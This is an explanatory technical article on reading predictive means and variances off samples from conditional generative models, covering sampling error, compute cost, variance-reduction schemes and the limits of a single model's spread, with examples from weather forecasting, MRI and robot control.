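# Estimating predictive mean and variance by sampling a conditional generative model, and when to trust the result

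## How a mean and a variance are read off a conditional generator

Regression predicts an output y from an input x, such as tomorrow's temperature from today's weather. An ordinary regression network returns one answer per input, usually an estimate of the average y for that x, without indicating how far the true value may be from it. A conditional generative model can provide that information. It takes the input and some random noise and returns one possible output, so running it many times on the same input, with new noise each time, produces a set of possible outputs. The set's mean is used as the prediction and its variance as the uncertainty.

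Weather services already issue forecasts this way, and researchers in medical imaging and engineering use the same method. It is easy to describe and run, but it is harder to tell whether the variance it produces is the right size. That depends on exactly what the method computes.

### Input, noise and generator

Write G(x, z) for the trained network, here called a conditional generator. The second argument, z, is a vector of random numbers known as latent noise, because no dataset records it. It comes from a fixed distribution called the prior, in most cases a standard normal, in which every component has mean 0 and variance 1. (In Bayesian statistics "prior" usually means what one believes about an unknown before measuring anything. Here it means only the distribution of the noise.)

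In the simplest designs G is deterministic, so the same x and z always give the same y. If x stays fixed and z varies, the outputs follow the predictive distribution for that x. Kneissl, Bülte and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Probabilistic Regression Using Diffusion Models*, contrast classical regression, which estimates the conditional mean of y given x, with probabilistic regression, which aims at the whole conditional distribution. Training adjusts G until its outputs for a given x are distributed roughly like the real ones.

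The noise-outsourcing lemma shows that one fixed function and a plain noise source can, in principle, imitate any distribution. *Error Analysis of Neural-Network-Based Engression* (Chen, Guo and Shen, 2026) states that for practically any pair of random quantities X and Y, there is a function f and a noise variable ε, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of X, such that Y = f(X, ε). When y is a single number, the function can treat ε as a percentile and return the value of y at that percentile of its distribution given x.

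The function need not be unique, and the noise can have fewer dimensions than the output. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, a Google DeepMind weather model that uses 32 random numbers to vary a global map of 84 quantities on a quarter-degree grid. The lemma establishes only that a suitable function exists, and training may not find one.

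### The procedure

Yang and Perdikaris (2018), in *Adversarial Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, give the recipe in the form that most later work follows. Once training has finished:

1. Fix the input x.
2. Draw N independent noise vectors z₁, …, z_N from the prior.
3. Compute the N outputs G(x, z₁), …, G(x, z_N).
4. Take the sample mean and the sample variance of those outputs.

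In symbols, with μ for the mean and σ² for the variance:

μ(x) ≈ (1/N) · Σᵢ G(x, zᵢ)

σ²(x) ≈ (1/N) · Σᵢ [G(x, zᵢ) − μ(x)]²

The same thing as pseudocode:

```
given: trained generator G, input x, number of draws N
for i = 1 to N:
    z[i] = new draw from the prior
    y[i] = G(x, z[i])
mean     = sum of y[i] / N
variance = sum of (y[i] - mean)^2 / N
```

If the output is an image or a weather map, the mean and variance are computed separately at each pixel or grid point, giving a map of means and a map of variances. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is in the same units as y. Yang and Perdikaris divide by N in the second formula, but many statisticians would divide by N − 1. The difference matters only when N is small.

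Both formulas describe the trained generator's predictive distribution. They contain no true outputs, so they can be computed just as easily for a badly trained generator.

As a small example, let G(x, z) = x + 2z with z standard normal, take x = 3, and suppose the five draws are as follows.

| Draw | z | G(3, z) | Distance from mean | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | 0.6 | −2.6 | 6.76 |
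| 2 | −0.4 | 2.2 | −1.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 7.84 |

The outputs sum to 16, so the mean is 3.2. The squared distances sum to 16.24, so the variance is about 3.25 and the standard deviation about 1.8. The exact predictive distribution for this toy generator is normal with mean 3 and variance 4. The gap between 3.25 and 4 is Monte Carlo error, which comes from using a finite number of samples and would shrink with more draws. If y were in reality x plus three times a standard normal variable, the true variance would be 9, but more draws from the generator would still bring the estimate closer to 4.

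### Where the noise enters in each kind of model

The procedure only requires that G can be sampled, so it applies to several families of model. The review *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) separates models that map a simple latent distribution to the data (adversarial networks, variational autoencoders and normalizing flows) from diffusion and flow-matching models, which reach the data distribution through a continuous process.

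A conditional generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. The discriminator learns to tell real pairs of input and output from pairs whose output came from the generator, while the generator learns to produce outputs that the discriminator misclassifies as real. The generator takes the noise z as an extra input beside x, and Dasgupta, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *A dimension-reduced variational approach for solving physics-based inverse problems*, note that the noise typically has far fewer dimensions than the output. Yang and Perdikaris train their generator this way and add a third network that recovers z from the output, to guard against collapse, in which the generator ignores its noise.

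A conditional variational autoencoder also uses a helper network, the encoder, during training. The encoder maps each true output and its input x to a normal distribution over z, and the decoder reconstructs the output from x and a draw from that distribution. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for the difference between the encoder's distribution and the prior. After training, the decoder alone serves as G. *Reconstructing the Aerosol State from Partial Observations with Generative Modeling* (2025) applies this method to airborne particles, using a decoder that takes a random latent vector and a set of partial observations and generates a plausible full state.

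Normalizing flows build G as a chain of invertible functions. Because these functions are invertible, one can compute the exact probability density that the model assigns to a training output, and training raises that density. The chain starts from the noise, which must have as many dimensions as the output for the chain to be invertible. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that large problems therefore need a great deal of memory.

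To train a diffusion model, one adds a known amount of normal noise to real outputs and fits a network to predict that noise, with x as an extra input. Generation starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. Kneissl and colleagues describe a single setting that moves between DDPM, a sampler that injects new noise during generation, and DDIM, which is deterministic after the start. In the recipe, G is the whole chain of steps and z is the starting noise plus any noise injected later.

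A flow-matching model also turns noise into an output gradually, by following a velocity field. For each training example, one picks a noise vector and a random point on the straight line from it to the real output, and fits the network to the velocity along that line. Generation uses noise only at the start and can take few steps. *LAFP* (2026), a method for learning control policies, uses three. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret, 2026) gives the corresponding recipe, which follows trajectories from N starting points and averages their endpoints to get the prediction.

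The last family keeps the simple form of the GAN generator and dispenses with the discriminator. It trains on a proper scoring rule, which is a penalty for a predicted distribution, given what actually happened, that is lowest on average when the prediction equals the true distribution. Chen and colleagues analyse one called the energy loss:

loss = average of |y − G(x, z)| − ½ · average of |G(x, z) − G(x, z′)|

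Here z and z′ are two independent draws, and the bars denote distance. The first term raises the loss when outputs land far from the truth. The second lowers it when outputs differ from each other, so a generator that always returns its best single guess gets no reduction. Training is an ordinary minimization, which Chen and colleagues contrast with the less stable two-player game of a GAN. For single-number outputs, the energy loss is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), long a standard measure in weather forecasting. FGN trains on CRPS with two samples per case.

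### Forward prediction and inverse problems

Most uses of the recipe are of two kinds. In forward prediction, x is a cause or a present state and y is what follows from it. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one such system, AIFS ENS. According to *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025), noise enters in the middle section of the network, and each new random seed yields another forecast, so forecasters can make as many as they need. The standard set has 50 perturbed forecasts and one control. The 50 also start from slightly different estimates of the present weather, so their variance combines the effect of the latent noise with uncertainty about x, which the textbook recipe holds fixed.

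A forecast several days long takes several passes through G. FGN advances six hours at a time and feeds each output back in as the next input, with a new noise vector at every step, so one 15-day forecast uses 60 noise vectors. Longer forecasts are now being tested. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), announced on 4 December, adapts AIFS ENS to forecasts up to six weeks ahead and uses one-day steps, partly to limit how much errors build up.

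The other common forward use of a conditional generator is to replace a physics simulator. Engineers who want to know how uncertainty in a material or a boundary condition affects the result would normally have to run the simulator many times. To avoid this, Yang and Perdikaris train a generator on a small amount of data, penalizing outputs that violate the governing equations, and then sample from it instead.

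In an inverse problem, the input x is an incomplete or noisy measurement, and y is the unknown that produced it. Several unknowns may fit the same measurement, which is why Dasgupta and colleagues object to methods that return a single solution. The better target is the posterior, the distribution of the unknown given the measurement. To train a conditional generator for it, one simulates the measurement that each known example of y would give and trains on the resulting pairs. The generator's samples for a new measurement then approximate draws from the posterior, and their average approximates the posterior mean.

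In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), for example, a scanner that records only part of the usual data finishes sooner but leaves the image underdetermined. *Product-of-Gaussian-Mixture Diffusion Models for Joint Nonlinear MRI Reconstruction* (2026) computes its variance maps pixel by pixel from 100 reconstructions of the same scan. *Cascaded Posterior Sampling With Diffusion Priors for highly Accelerated MRI* (2026) averages only five reconstructions, on scans with a tenth or a fifteenth of the data. With a fifteenth of the data, its uncertainty was about ten times lower when the scanner skipped data along two dimensions than when it skipped along one, so the map depends on which measurements are missing as well as how many. This second system trains its networks on images alone and uses the measurement only during sampling. The whole sampling algorithm therefore serves as G, and the mean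 and variance formulas still apply unchanged.

### What two numbers leave out

For example, a robot might learn to steer around an obstacle from experts who passed it on one side (−1) half the time and on the other (+1) the other half. A perfect generator reproduces this split, so computing the mean and variance from its samples gives 0 and 1. But an action of 0, which no expert took and the generator never produces, would drive the robot straight into the obstacle.

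An ordinary regression network trained on squared error gives the same bad answer directly. If it always predicts a, its average squared error is a² + 1, which is smallest at a = 0. *LAFP* gives this merging of distinct actions as its reason for using a flow-matching policy, and *Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026), also on robot control, calls it mode-averaging. The effect is milder in weather forecasting, where Lang and Magnusson attribute the overly smooth fields of the first machine-learned forecasts to training on squared error.

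Even together, the mean and variance cannot distinguish the perfect generator here from one that simply returns z, a standard normal number. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, but the standard normal generator's most likely action is 0. The energy loss does distinguish them. Against the experts' behaviour, always answering 0 scores 1.0 on average, the standard normal generator about 0.60, and the perfect generator 0.5, where lower is better. So a model can learn the two modes correctly in training, and the user can still lose them by keeping only the mean and variance.

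A large variance also does not show why the samples differ. *LM-X* (2026) points out that varied samples from a robot-control model may reflect several valid ways to act or unpredictable control, and it trains a separate variance output for that reason.

Variance maps also omit how the parts of an output vary together. Suppose rainfall at two stations has a variance of 1 at each. The map is the same however the two are related, but the variance of their total is 4 if they always rise and fall together, 2 if they are independent, and 0 if one always rises by as much as the other falls.

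Keeping the samples solves both problems. Adding the two stations' rainfall within each sample and taking the variance of the sums gives the variance of the total, and a histogram of the samples can show two modes. A forecaster can also count how many samples contain an event. For example, ECMWF reports that, 17 days ahead, 45 of the AIFS-SUBS forecasts contained the stratospheric warming of 10 November. Yang and Perdikaris (2018), in *Physics-informed deep generative models*, plot only the mean and variance of their solutions, but stress that the generator describes the full, non-normal distribution. The mean and variance are usually an adequate summary when the output's distribution has one mode and no totals are needed.

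### Terms for judging the variance

Even where a mean and a variance suffice, the variance can be wrong, and a few terms help explain how. Data noise, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is the variation in the true output that remains when the input is known exactly. It depends on what the input records. For example, Alet and colleagues treat weather processes too fine for their data as noise, although a fuller description of the atmosphere might make some of them predictable.

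Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about which model is right. It comes from finite data and imperfect training, so more data or better training would reduce it. The latent noise in a single trained generator is meant to represent aleatoric uncertainty, and FGN uses four separately trained models to represent model uncertainty.

A model is calibrated when its 90% intervals contain the true output about 90% of the time, and likewise for other levels. The share of true outputs that fall inside their intervals is called the coverage.

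Tsakonas and colleagues warn that when a flow-matching model is given an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those it was trained on, it can produce coherent, plausible outputs that hardly differ from one another. In that case, the estimated variance is small even though no training data supports the prediction.

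## How many samples are needed and what they cost

In the toy example above, the variance estimated from five draws was 3.25, while the generator's true variance was 4. Standard formulas give the likely size of this Monte Carlo error for any number of draws.

### The error of the mean

Fix x, and let σ² be the variance of the generator's outputs for that x. The sum of N independent draws has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N to get the mean divides its variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. The standard error of an estimate is its standard deviation, as Ahn and Fessler (2003), in *Standard Errors of Mean, Variance, and Standard Deviation Estimators*, define it, so

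standard error of the mean = σ/√N

The same rule covers the average of any function of the output. Haji-Ali, Pereyra and colleagues (2024) state it in that general form in *Bayesian computation with generative diffusion models by Multilevel Monte Carlo*. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. In practice the mean rarely needs many, because with 100 samples its error is a tenth of σ, which is small compared with the prediction's own uncertainty of σ.

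### The error of the variance

The variance estimate has two faults, a bias and a random scatter. The bias arises because the formula measures distances from the sample mean, and the sample mean sits closer to the draws than the true mean does. On average the squared distances come out too small by exactly the variance of the sample mean:

average of (1/N) · Σᵢ [yᵢ − sample mean]² = σ² − σ²/N = σ² · (N − 1)/N

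Dividing the sum of squared deviations by N, as Yang and Perdikaris do, gives a variance that is 20% too low on average with five draws and 1% too low with 100. Dividing by N − 1 removes the bias. In the toy example, this changes the variance from 16.24/5 = 3.25 to 16.24/4 = 4.06. With two samples, dividing by N would halve the variance, which matters for methods that compute a variance during training. Bendel, Ahmad and Schniter, in *A Regularized Conditional GAN for Posterior Sampling in Image Recovery Problems*, use the N − 1 form there and prove it unbiased for two or more samples. The square root of an unbiased variance still underestimates σ on average, by about 6% for five normal draws and 0.25% for 100.

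The scatter is usually the larger problem. Write μ₄ for the average fourth power of an output's distance from the mean. For independent draws, the variance estimate with divisor N − 1 has

variance of the estimate = (1/N) · [μ₄ − σ⁴ · (N − 3)/(N − 1)]

If the outputs are normal, μ₄ equals 3σ⁴ and the expression reduces to 2σ⁴/(N − 1). The estimated variance then has a relative error of √(2/(N − 1)). Taking the square root halves a small relative error, so the estimated standard deviation has a relative error of about 1/√(2(N − 1)). This error does not depend on σ or the size of the network.

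For a generator with normal outputs and σ = 2, the numbers are as follows.

| Samples N | Standard error of the mean | Relative error of the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 35% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 2% |
| 5,000 | 0.03 | 1% |

By these figures, a standard deviation map built from five MRI reconstructions has an error of roughly a third at each pixel, and the 50 perturbed forecasts of the ECMWF system estimate the standard deviation at one place with an error of about 10%. For most purposes, 100 samples seem a sensible default. Haji-Ali and colleagues say quantitative imaging needs hundreds or thousands, because users there also want probabilities and other averages.

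### Where these figures mislead

The percentages in the table assume normal outputs. For other distributions, the error depends on the kurtosis, μ₄/σ⁴, which is 3 for a normal distribution. With many samples, the relative error of the standard deviation is about half of √((kurtosis − 1)/N). A Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, has a kurtosis of 6, so 100 samples give an error of 11%, compared with 7% for a normal distribution. The robot that passes an obstacle at −1 or +1 with equal probability has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value, and 100 samples are enough to estimate its standard deviation to better than 1%. If the fourth moment is infinite, as it is for some very heavy-tailed distributions, the formula does not give a finite error.

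Rare modes are more dangerous because the samples may contain no sign of them. Suppose 99% of a generator's outputs are centered at 0 and the other 1% at 20, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group. The rare mode raises the overall standard deviation from 2 to about 2.8. A set of 100 samples misses that mode with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and the estimated standard deviation is then near 2. One hit is about equally likely and gives an estimate near 2.8, while two hits give an estimate near 3.4.

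The formula accounts for this if the true fourth moment is known. The kurtosis here is about 26, so reaching the 7% error of the normal case would take about 1,300 samples instead of 100. But a user who estimates the fourth moment from the same 100 samples, and happens to have missed the mode, will get a kurtosis near 3 and conclude that 100 samples are enough. It takes about 300 samples to reduce the probability of missing a 1% mode to 5%.

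Maps raise a different problem because they contain so many estimates. A 128 × 128 image has 16,384 pixels. If every pixel had the same true spread and independent normal errors, about 44 pixels would still show a standard deviation more than 21% too high or too low with 100 samples. Neighbouring pixels in a real image are correlated, so the errors would form patches that a reader could mistake for structure. Drawing a second set of samples with fresh noise is an easy way to check whether a bright spot in the map is real.

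A full covariance matrix, which records how every pair of pixels varies together, needs far more samples than a map of variances. For the 128 × 128 image, the matrix has about 134 million distinct entries. Once the mean is subtracted, N samples span at most N − 1 independent directions, so the estimated matrix has rank at most N − 1. With 100 samples, the estimated variance is exactly zero along at least 16,285 of the 16,384 directions, even if the generator varies along them. A user who needs the variance of only one total can avoid the matrix by summing within each sample, as with the two rainfall stations. The result has the same 7% error as the estimate for a single pixel.

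### What each sample costs

A GAN, a variational autoencoder's decoder or a generator trained on the energy loss needs one pass through the network per sample. Yang and Perdikaris say the computation for this step is negligible compared with training. Their networks were tiny, with four hidden layers of 50 units in one of the main tests, and the alternative took a lot of computation. For another test problem, they ran a conventional solver 2,000 times to get a reference solution.

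For diffusion and flow-matching models, the compute per sample grows in proportion to the number of steps. Haji-Ali and colleagues say that a standard diffusion model produces accurate samples with about 1,000 steps, which they consider too slow for most work that needs many samples. Samplers that skip steps use much less compute. In *Antithetic Noise in Diffusion Models*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 50 steps for unconditional image models and 20 for conditional ones. But skipping steps also changes the distribution of the outputs, which is called discretization error. The result is a different generator G with its own mean and variance, and drawing more samples from it does not recover the mean and variance of the 1,000-step version.

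The gap in sampling time between models used to be much larger. In 2023, Bendel and colleagues timed how long different models took to generate four MRI reconstructions from one scan. Their GAN took 217 milliseconds. A Langevin sampler, which makes each image through many small random adjustments, took 14 minutes, nearly 4,000 times as long. They ran the Langevin sampler on only 72 of their 2,376 test images to limit the run to six days.

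Few-step generators have since closed much of this gap. MeanFlow, a kind of flow-matching model, learns the average velocity over the whole path from noise to output, so it can generate a sample in a single evaluation. *Uncertainty in a Single Pass* (Lv, Xing and colleagues, 2026) puts its speed-up over multi-step flow matching at 10 to 100 times, and reports that 500 passes through a MeanFlow network took 8.4 seconds, or about 17 milliseconds a pass. At that rate, drawing 100 samples one after another would take the following times.

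| Steps per sample | Network passes | Time at 17 ms a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (GAN, MeanFlow) | 100 | 1.7 seconds |
| 3 (the *LAFP* robot policy) | 300 | 5 seconds |
| 20 | 2,000 | 34 seconds |
| 50 | 5,000 | 85 seconds |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 28 minutes |

Real networks differ a good deal in size, so the ratios are more useful than the times.

Forecasting step by step further multiplies the number of network passes. FGN uses 60 passes per 15-day forecast, so 50 forecasts take 3,000. If each six-hour step needed 20 denoising steps, the total would be 60,000.

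Separate processors can produce samples at the same time because the samples do not depend on each other. Dasgupta and colleagues count this as an advantage over Markov chain Monte Carlo, an older family of methods that produces each sample from the one before. But the denoising steps within one sample and the time steps within one forecast still have to run in order.

### Getting more out of each sample

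The σ/√N rule assumes independent draws, and a user can often do better by choosing the noise vectors together. The simplest scheme is antithetic sampling: for each noise vector z, also run the generator on −z. A standard normal distribution is symmetric, so −z is as valid a draw as z. If the two outputs tend to fall on opposite sides of the mean, their errors partly cancel. With ρ for the correlation between the outputs of a pair, the average of a pair has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2, and averaging N/2 pairs gives

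standard error of the mean = √(1 + ρ) · σ/√N

In the toy generator 3 + 2z the correlation is exactly −1, and a single pair gives the mean without error.

Trained networks come close to this. Jia and colleagues compared paired images after subtracting the average image, and found mean correlations between −0.77 and −0.86 for three unconditional diffusion models. The correlations were weaker for two conditional models, at −0.54 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and −0.45 for DiT, a transformer model. They attribute the negative correlations to the denoising network being nearly an odd function, which means that reversing the sign of its input roughly reverses the sign of its output, apart from a constant shift. Each denoising step then preserves the opposition between the two images. They have evidence for this symmetry but no general proof.

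The reduction in the number of samples needed depends heavily on the quantity being averaged. For simple image statistics such as brightness, contrast and the average pixel value, antithetic and related schemes matched the accuracy of 3 to 136 times as many independent samples. The largest gains came from unconditional models; for the two conditional models, antithetic pairs gave factors between about 3 and 19. Gains were much smaller on inverse problems. When Jia and colleagues reconstructed 200 damaged face images and estimated the average reconstruction error for each, pairing matched only 1.3 to 1.8 times as many independent samples. For a medical image, the factor was about 1.4. Part of the difference is probably because reconstruction error measures distance from the true image, and both members of a pair can be far from it at once.

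Pairing can make the variance estimate worse. In the toy generator, z and −z give outputs at the same distance from the mean, so the second draw adds no information about the spread. A hundred paired draws then estimate the standard deviation only as accurately as 50 independent ones, with an error of 10% instead of the 7% that 100 independent draws would give. The same formula applies, but ρ is now the correlation between squared distances, which is close to +1 for any generator that is nearly linear in its noise. Jia and colleagues measured gains for averages and none for the variance across samples. Someone who mainly wants the spread should draw independent noise unless a test on their generator shows that pairs help.

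Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling replaces random noise vectors with a set of points that cover the space evenly. For well-behaved functions, its error falls almost in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N, and a randomized version can approach 1/N^1.5 for very smooth ones. Repeating the randomization also gives an estimate of the error. However, the error can include a factor that grows like (log N)^d, where d is the number of noise components, and an image model may have thousands. Jia and colleagues still found gains close to those of antithetic pairs on small images. For brightness, both methods were as accurate as about 32 times as many independent samples. With Stable Diffusion, quasi-Monte Carlo matched the accuracy of 8 times as many independent samples, and antithetic pairs matched that of 19 times as many.

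Unlike pairing, evenly spread points can in principle improve the variance estimate too, because they cover small and large values of z in the right proportions. They seem best suited to generators with a short noise vector. FGN's would be short enough for a single six-hour step, which uses 32 numbers, but a 15-day forecast uses 1,920.

Control variates use a quantity h(z) that is correlated with the output and has a known mean. The user subtracts a multiple of h's sampling error from the estimate. The best multiple reduces the variance of the estimate to 1 − r² times its original value, where r is the correlation, so a correlation of 0.9 would save a little over 80% of the samples. For estimating the mean, h can be a component of z, whose average is 0. For estimating the variance, h can be the square of a component, whose average is 1, and in the toy generator this recovers the variance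 of 4 exactly. A good h is hard to find when thousands of noise components each contribute a little.

Multilevel Monte Carlo instead attacks the cost of many-step diffusion. It draws many cheap samples with few steps, then estimates the error of skipping steps from a small number of expensive pairs. In its simplest form:

average with 1,000 steps = average with 50 steps + average of (1,000-step output − 50-step output)

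The two outputs in a pair share as much of their random noise as possible, so their difference varies little and a few pairs are enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that the variance of the difference is 2% of the variance of the output. Then 130 samples that each use few network passes, plus nine pairs, match the accuracy of 100 full samples with about 16,000 network passes instead of 100,000. Haji-Ali and colleagues report savings of the same order, with 4 to 8 times less computation at equal accuracy on three imaging problems. Their method can estimate the average of any function of the output, so it also gives the variance, which is the average of y² minus the square of the average of y.

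### Computing the variance without sampling

For flow-matching models there is also a formula for the variance. During training, such a model sees mixtures s = t·y + (1 − t)·z of a real output y and noise z, with t between 0 and 1. Lv and colleagues derive the variance of y given s in four steps, shown here for a single-number output:

1. Given y, the mixture s is normal with mean t·y and variance (1 − t)².
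2. The ideal velocity v(s, t) is the average of y − z given s. Since y − s = (1 − t)(y − z), the average of y given s is m(s) = s + (1 − t) · v(s, t).
3. For any quantity seen through normal noise, the slope of this average is proportional to the remaining variance: m′(s) = t/(1 − t)² · Var(y | s).
4. Combining the two gives Var(y | s) = ((1 − t)²/t) · [1 + (1 − t) · v′(s, t)], where v′ is the slope of the velocity with respect to s.

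For an image, v′ becomes a matrix of slopes, and its diagonal gives a variance for each pixel. The user only needs to differentiate the existing network, not retrain it.

The formula gives the variance that remains once the half-finished state s is known, so it matches the variance estimated by sampling only when t is close to 0. If the outputs have a variance of 4, as in the toy example, the formula gives 0.8 at t = 0.5, because s already contains much of the information about the output. It approaches 4 only as t approaches 0, where s is pure noise. But the factor (1 − t)²/t becomes very large there. At t = 0.01 it is about 98, so an error of 0.01 in the slope of the velocity changes the variance by nearly 1. Lv and colleagues use t = 0.01 for their one-step estimate. They note that a trained network can give negative variances at small t, which they set to zero in the overall score.

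The tests used unconditional models of small photographs and brain scans. On the photographs, the rank correlation across images between estimated uncertainty and actual reconstruction error rose from 0.68 to 0.97 as t increased from 0.3 to 0.9, the range reported. This is good evidence that the formula can rank half-finished images by difficulty, but weak evidence that it can replace sampling for estimating the spread of a conditional generator's outputs.

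The method also takes substantial computation, despite the paper's title. Computing the full matrix of slopes is infeasible for an image, so Lv and colleagues estimate its diagonal with 64 random probes, which reintroduces some sampling error. This took 9.2 seconds, against 8.4 seconds for the 500 network passes mentioned above. In the same time, a one-step generator could draw about 550 samples, enough to estimate the standard deviation to 3%.

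UA-Flow, another method for flow-matching models, also computes a variance without repeated draws. In *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance*, Lao Beyer and Karaman (2026) train the network to predict the variance of its own velocity error, then carry that variance along the path from one fixed noise vector. The resulting variance describes how reliable that one sample is, not how samples vary over latent noise, so a user cannot substitute it for σ² in the recipe.

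### What more samples converge to

Drawing more samples brings the estimated mean and variance closer to the trained model's own, as the toy generator showed. Whether those values are right depends on the model. Ray, Murgoitio-Esandi and colleagues (2023), in *Solution of physics-based inverse problems using conditional generative adversarial networks*, prove that averages under their GAN approach the true posterior averages as the number of trainable parameters grows. This convergence does not depend on the number of samples drawn. Ray and colleagues assume that training finds the best generator of each size, and that these generators converge to the true joint distribution of unknowns and measurements.

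## What the spread of one trained model can and cannot measure

Drawing enough samples makes the Monte Carlo error negligible and leaves the variance of one trained generator. Retraining the network from a different random start or on a fresh sample of data would give different weights and usually a different mean and variance. Sampling holds the weights fixed, so it does not measure this uncertainty. The law of total variance shows how much this omission can matter.

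### The law of total variance

Write W for the network's weights, and suppose that many values of W fit the training data about equally well. Treat W as random, with more probability on the values that fit better. Then

Var(y | x) = E_W[ Var_z(y | x, W) ] + Var_W( E_z[y | x, W] )

E_W and Var_W are the average and variance over weights, and E_z and Var_z are the same quantities over latent noise. The first term is the variance of a single network's outputs, averaged over the plausible networks. The second is the variance of the networks' mean predictions, so it is large when the networks disagree about the mean.

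*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) applies the law to Bayesian neural networks with latent variables. These networks compute y = f(x, z; W) + ε, a conditional generator plus a small normal error ε, but training gives a probability distribution over the weights W instead of a single value. The paper calls the first term aleatoric, because it comes from z and ε, and the second epistemic, because more data would normally narrow the distribution over W.

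Suppose the toy generator is G(x, z) = w·x + 2z, and the data leave three equally plausible values for the slope w: 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1.

| Input x | Mean predictions of the three networks | First term | Second term | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7, 3.0, 3.3 | 4 | 0.06 | 4.06 |
| 30 | 27, 30, 33 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Someone who trains one network gets one of the three slopes. Sampling z then gives a variance near 4 at both inputs. That is almost the whole variance at x = 3 but only 40% of it at x = 30, and more samples do not help, because estimating the second term takes at least two values of W. (Methods for obtaining them come later, under model uncertainty.)

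Depeweg and colleagues tested the split on small problems, using entropy, a measure of unpredictability that divides in the same way as variance. In one problem, y was close to 10 sin x half the time and 10 cos x the other half. The true variance of y is 26 at x = 0, where the curves are 10 apart, and falls to 1 where they cross, near x = 0.8. Most of the 750 training points lay near x = 0 and few at high x. The estimated data noise was correctly lowest near the crossing, while the estimated model uncertainty rose with x as the data thinned out. A user looking only at the spread over z would have seen high uncertainty at x = 0, where the network had the most data.

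The distinction matters when choosing which measurements to make next. Depeweg and colleagues selected new training points over 150 rounds, using either the network's epistemic term or its total uncertainty. Selecting by the epistemic term gave better predictions on two of three problems, with test log-likelihoods (higher is better) of −1.79 against −1.92 and 1.18 against 0.57. On the third, the two-curve problem, the results were about equal because the total uncertainty there also rose where data were scarce.

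Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, apply the same law to each denoising step of a diffusion model. With the weights and the half-finished output fixed, the variance of a step is the variance of the noise the sampler adds, which follows a preset schedule. Uncertainty about the weights appears only in the second term. They conclude that the variance of the samples alone does not show whether a model lacks knowledge.

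### When the spread equals the data noise

The recipe estimates Var_z(y | x, W) for one W. This equals the true data noise only if training has recovered the variance of the true conditional distribution. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026) notes that physicists can often anticipate the errors of conventional simulations and trace them to particular approximations, whereas a generative network has no built-in way to diagnose what it is missing. The spread of its samples can be too small, as in collapse, or too large, when fitting error appears as data noise.

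A good fit to the training data does not settle the matter either. Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, show this with a network of one hidden unit, whose output is W(x + z) whenever x + z is positive. For any nonzero C, replace the weight W by W/C and each training example's noise value z by (C − 1)x + Cz. The two changes cancel, so every training output stays the same:

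(W/C) · [x + (C − 1)x + Cz] = W(x + z)

The new noise values depend on x, but for a new input the user draws z from the prior without regard to x, so the changes no longer cancel. With C = 0.8 and x large enough that x + z is almost always positive, the predicted mean is 25% too high and the predicted variance is 56% too high.

More data do not remove this problem. Yacoby and colleagues prove that, when the inputs are large enough relative to the noise, the probability that some rescaled solution scores better than the true one approaches 1 as the dataset grows. This happens because the rescaled noise values are smaller on average when C is slightly below 1, and a normal prior gives smaller values higher density. The proof applies to methods that infer a noise value for each training example together with the weights. A GAN or a generator trained on the energy loss draws z independently of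 x during training, so it should not have this problem.

### The spread as an estimate of the network's own error

Yang and Perdikaris make the stronger claim that the spread of a single generator's samples can also measure the network's own approximation error. They base this on problems where the true answer is known.

The first is a differential equation on the interval from −1 to 1. Its solution is sin(πx) when the values at both ends are exactly zero. To add uncertainty, Yang and Perdikaris gave each end value a random error with variance 0.05. They trained on 20 realizations per boundary point and penalized violations of the equation at 100 points in the interval. They then plotted the means and the distributions at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5 against those from the 2,000 conventional solutions mentioned earlier, each with new random end values. They interpreted the generator's spread as the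 sum of the boundary randomness and the network's own uncertainty.

The law of total variance does not support the second half of that reading. By the earlier formula for Monte Carlo error, 20 draws determine the standard deviation of a normal boundary value only to within about 16%. Another 20 draws would have produced a different generator, so even one that matched its 20 draws perfectly would inherit this error, and its spread would not reveal it.

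The clearest test of the claim is the Burgers equation, which describes a wave that steepens into a shock. Yang and Perdikaris trained on 150 noise-free values, 50 from the initial state and 50 from each boundary, and enforced the equation at 10,000 other points. The generator's mean had a relative error of 4.1%, and its outputs still varied with z. Yang and Perdikaris argue that this spread cannot represent data noise, because the equation has a single solution and the data are exact. They interpret it as an estimate of the error due to the finite number of training data.

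The spread here cannot come from data noise, but its size need not match the error. A network that fit noise-free data perfectly would return the same solution for every z and have zero spread. A network that ignored z and always returned the same wrong solution would also have zero spread. Any nonzero spread depends on how training went and on the loss function. This objection is an inference from the method, not a result that Yang and Perdikaris report.

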